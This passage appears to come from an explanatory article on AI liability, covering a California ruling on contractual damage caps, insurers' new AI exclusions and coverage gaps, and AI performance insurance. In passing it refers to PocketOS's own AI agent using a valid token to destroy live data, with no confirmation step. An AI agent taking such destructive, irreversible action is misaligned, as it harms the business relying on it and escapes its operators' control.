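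In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), California's Supreme Court held that a company cannot use a contract to cap its damages for wilfully injuring someone. That rule would rarely help after an AI accident, because a company that carelessly leaves out a confirmation step has not wilfully injured anyone. A large customer can negotiate a higher cap or a promise that the vendor will pay for certain losses, but a small one usually has to accept the standard terms.

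### What insurers exclude

Insurance might cover what the contracts do not, but insurers have begun to exclude AI. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion that removes coverage for claims arising from almost any use of AI under several kinds of business liability policy. That November, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans at the time to use them. Since January 2026, insurers that use standard forms from the data company Verisk have also been able to exclude harm arising from generative AI in their general liability policies.

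The exclusions are optional, so their effect depends on each policy. PocketOS might have had trouble getting a claim paid even without one. General liability insurance mainly covers injuries and damage to tangible property, and the standard American form does not count electronic data as tangible. Cyber insurance is more likely to pay for restoring data and for lost business, but some cyber policies cover only attacks by outsiders, and PocketOS's own agent used a valid token.

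Insurance exclusions can also make liability less useful to victims. If a court orders a small deployer to pay but its insurer does not have to contribute, the victim may collect very little. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) argues that the insurance available will affect how much liability it is reasonable to impose.

Some insurers see a business opportunity instead. In 2025 Armilla, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began selling cover for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. An insurer that sells such a policy has a reason to inspect the system first. It could require a company like PocketOS to use tokens that cannot delete live data and to store backups somewhere else, precautions that would have prevented most of the damage.
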